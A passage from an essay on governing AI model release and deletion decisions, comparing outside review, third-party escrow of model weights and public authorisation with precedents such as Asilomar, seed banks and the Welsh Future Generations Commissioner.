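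| Outside review before release | Mistral and Z.AI, with testers they selected; scientific journals | Delay, and the risk of a leak | Possible victims of misuse |
| Custody of the weights by a third party | Software companies, for source code; seed banks, for crops | Storage, security and a second target for thieves | Researchers, later generations and customers of a failed company |
| Public authorisation | The European Union, for genetically modified crops; China has proposed export licences for some models' weights | Delay, paperwork and a possible advantage for large companies | Whoever the authority chooses to protect |

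Notice gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't let them change the decision unless the developer is willing to reconsider. It also has to arrive promptly. Brown Weiss describes a chemical spill into the Rhine where nobody notified the countries downstream for more than 24 hours, although an international agreement required notification. OpenAI's 15 days' notice for GPT-4o in ChatGPT may have been enough for users to save their conversations, but it was hardly enough for a campaign to find another host for the model.

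Outside review can affect the decision itself. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers and seek outside advice about risky ones. The agreement had no legal force, and an author could still post a rejected paper elsewhere. Mistral and Z.AI likewise chose their own testers and kept the final decision. A review gives affected people more say if someone other than the developer appoints the reviewers and the developer must publicly explain any decision to reject their advice.

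Reviewers also need time. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the participants agreed on conditions for resuming. The participants were mostly scientists, so the public had little direct say. A similar pause in AI would be harder to arrange, because the developers are companies competing in several countries.

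Software companies commonly deposit source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the company fails. Seed banks offer similar protection over longer periods. In 2015 a research centre that the Syrian war had driven from Aleppo withdrew duplicate seeds from a vault in Svalbard, Norway, to rebuild its collection. A custodian could hold an AI model's encrypted weights under similar terms, as a backup to a promise like Anthropic's. Someone would have to decide in advance who could use the weights and when, or the custodian would become another company controlling other people's access.

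Public authorisation is the only one of these methods that can stop an unwilling developer, but it applies only within the authority's jurisdiction. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if countries decide separately, the one that judges an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Requiring several approvals brings back the problem with vetoes. If three agencies must all approve a release and each independently rejects 10% of beneficial ones, together they will block about 27% of them. Authorisation also doesn't guarantee the public a say. The EU invites public comments on applications to sell genetically modified crops. China has invited comments on its draft export rules, which is different from consulting people about each model.

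None of these methods lets people not yet born speak for themselves. Brown Weiss suggests that a representative like a court-appointed guardian could take part in official decisions for them, or an ombudsman could investigate complaints and warn of dangers. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. A similar official reviewing a developer's plan to delete a model could ask what the deletion would make impossible, whether anything else could serve instead, and what it would cost to keep a copy, without needing to guess what a historian will want in 2060.
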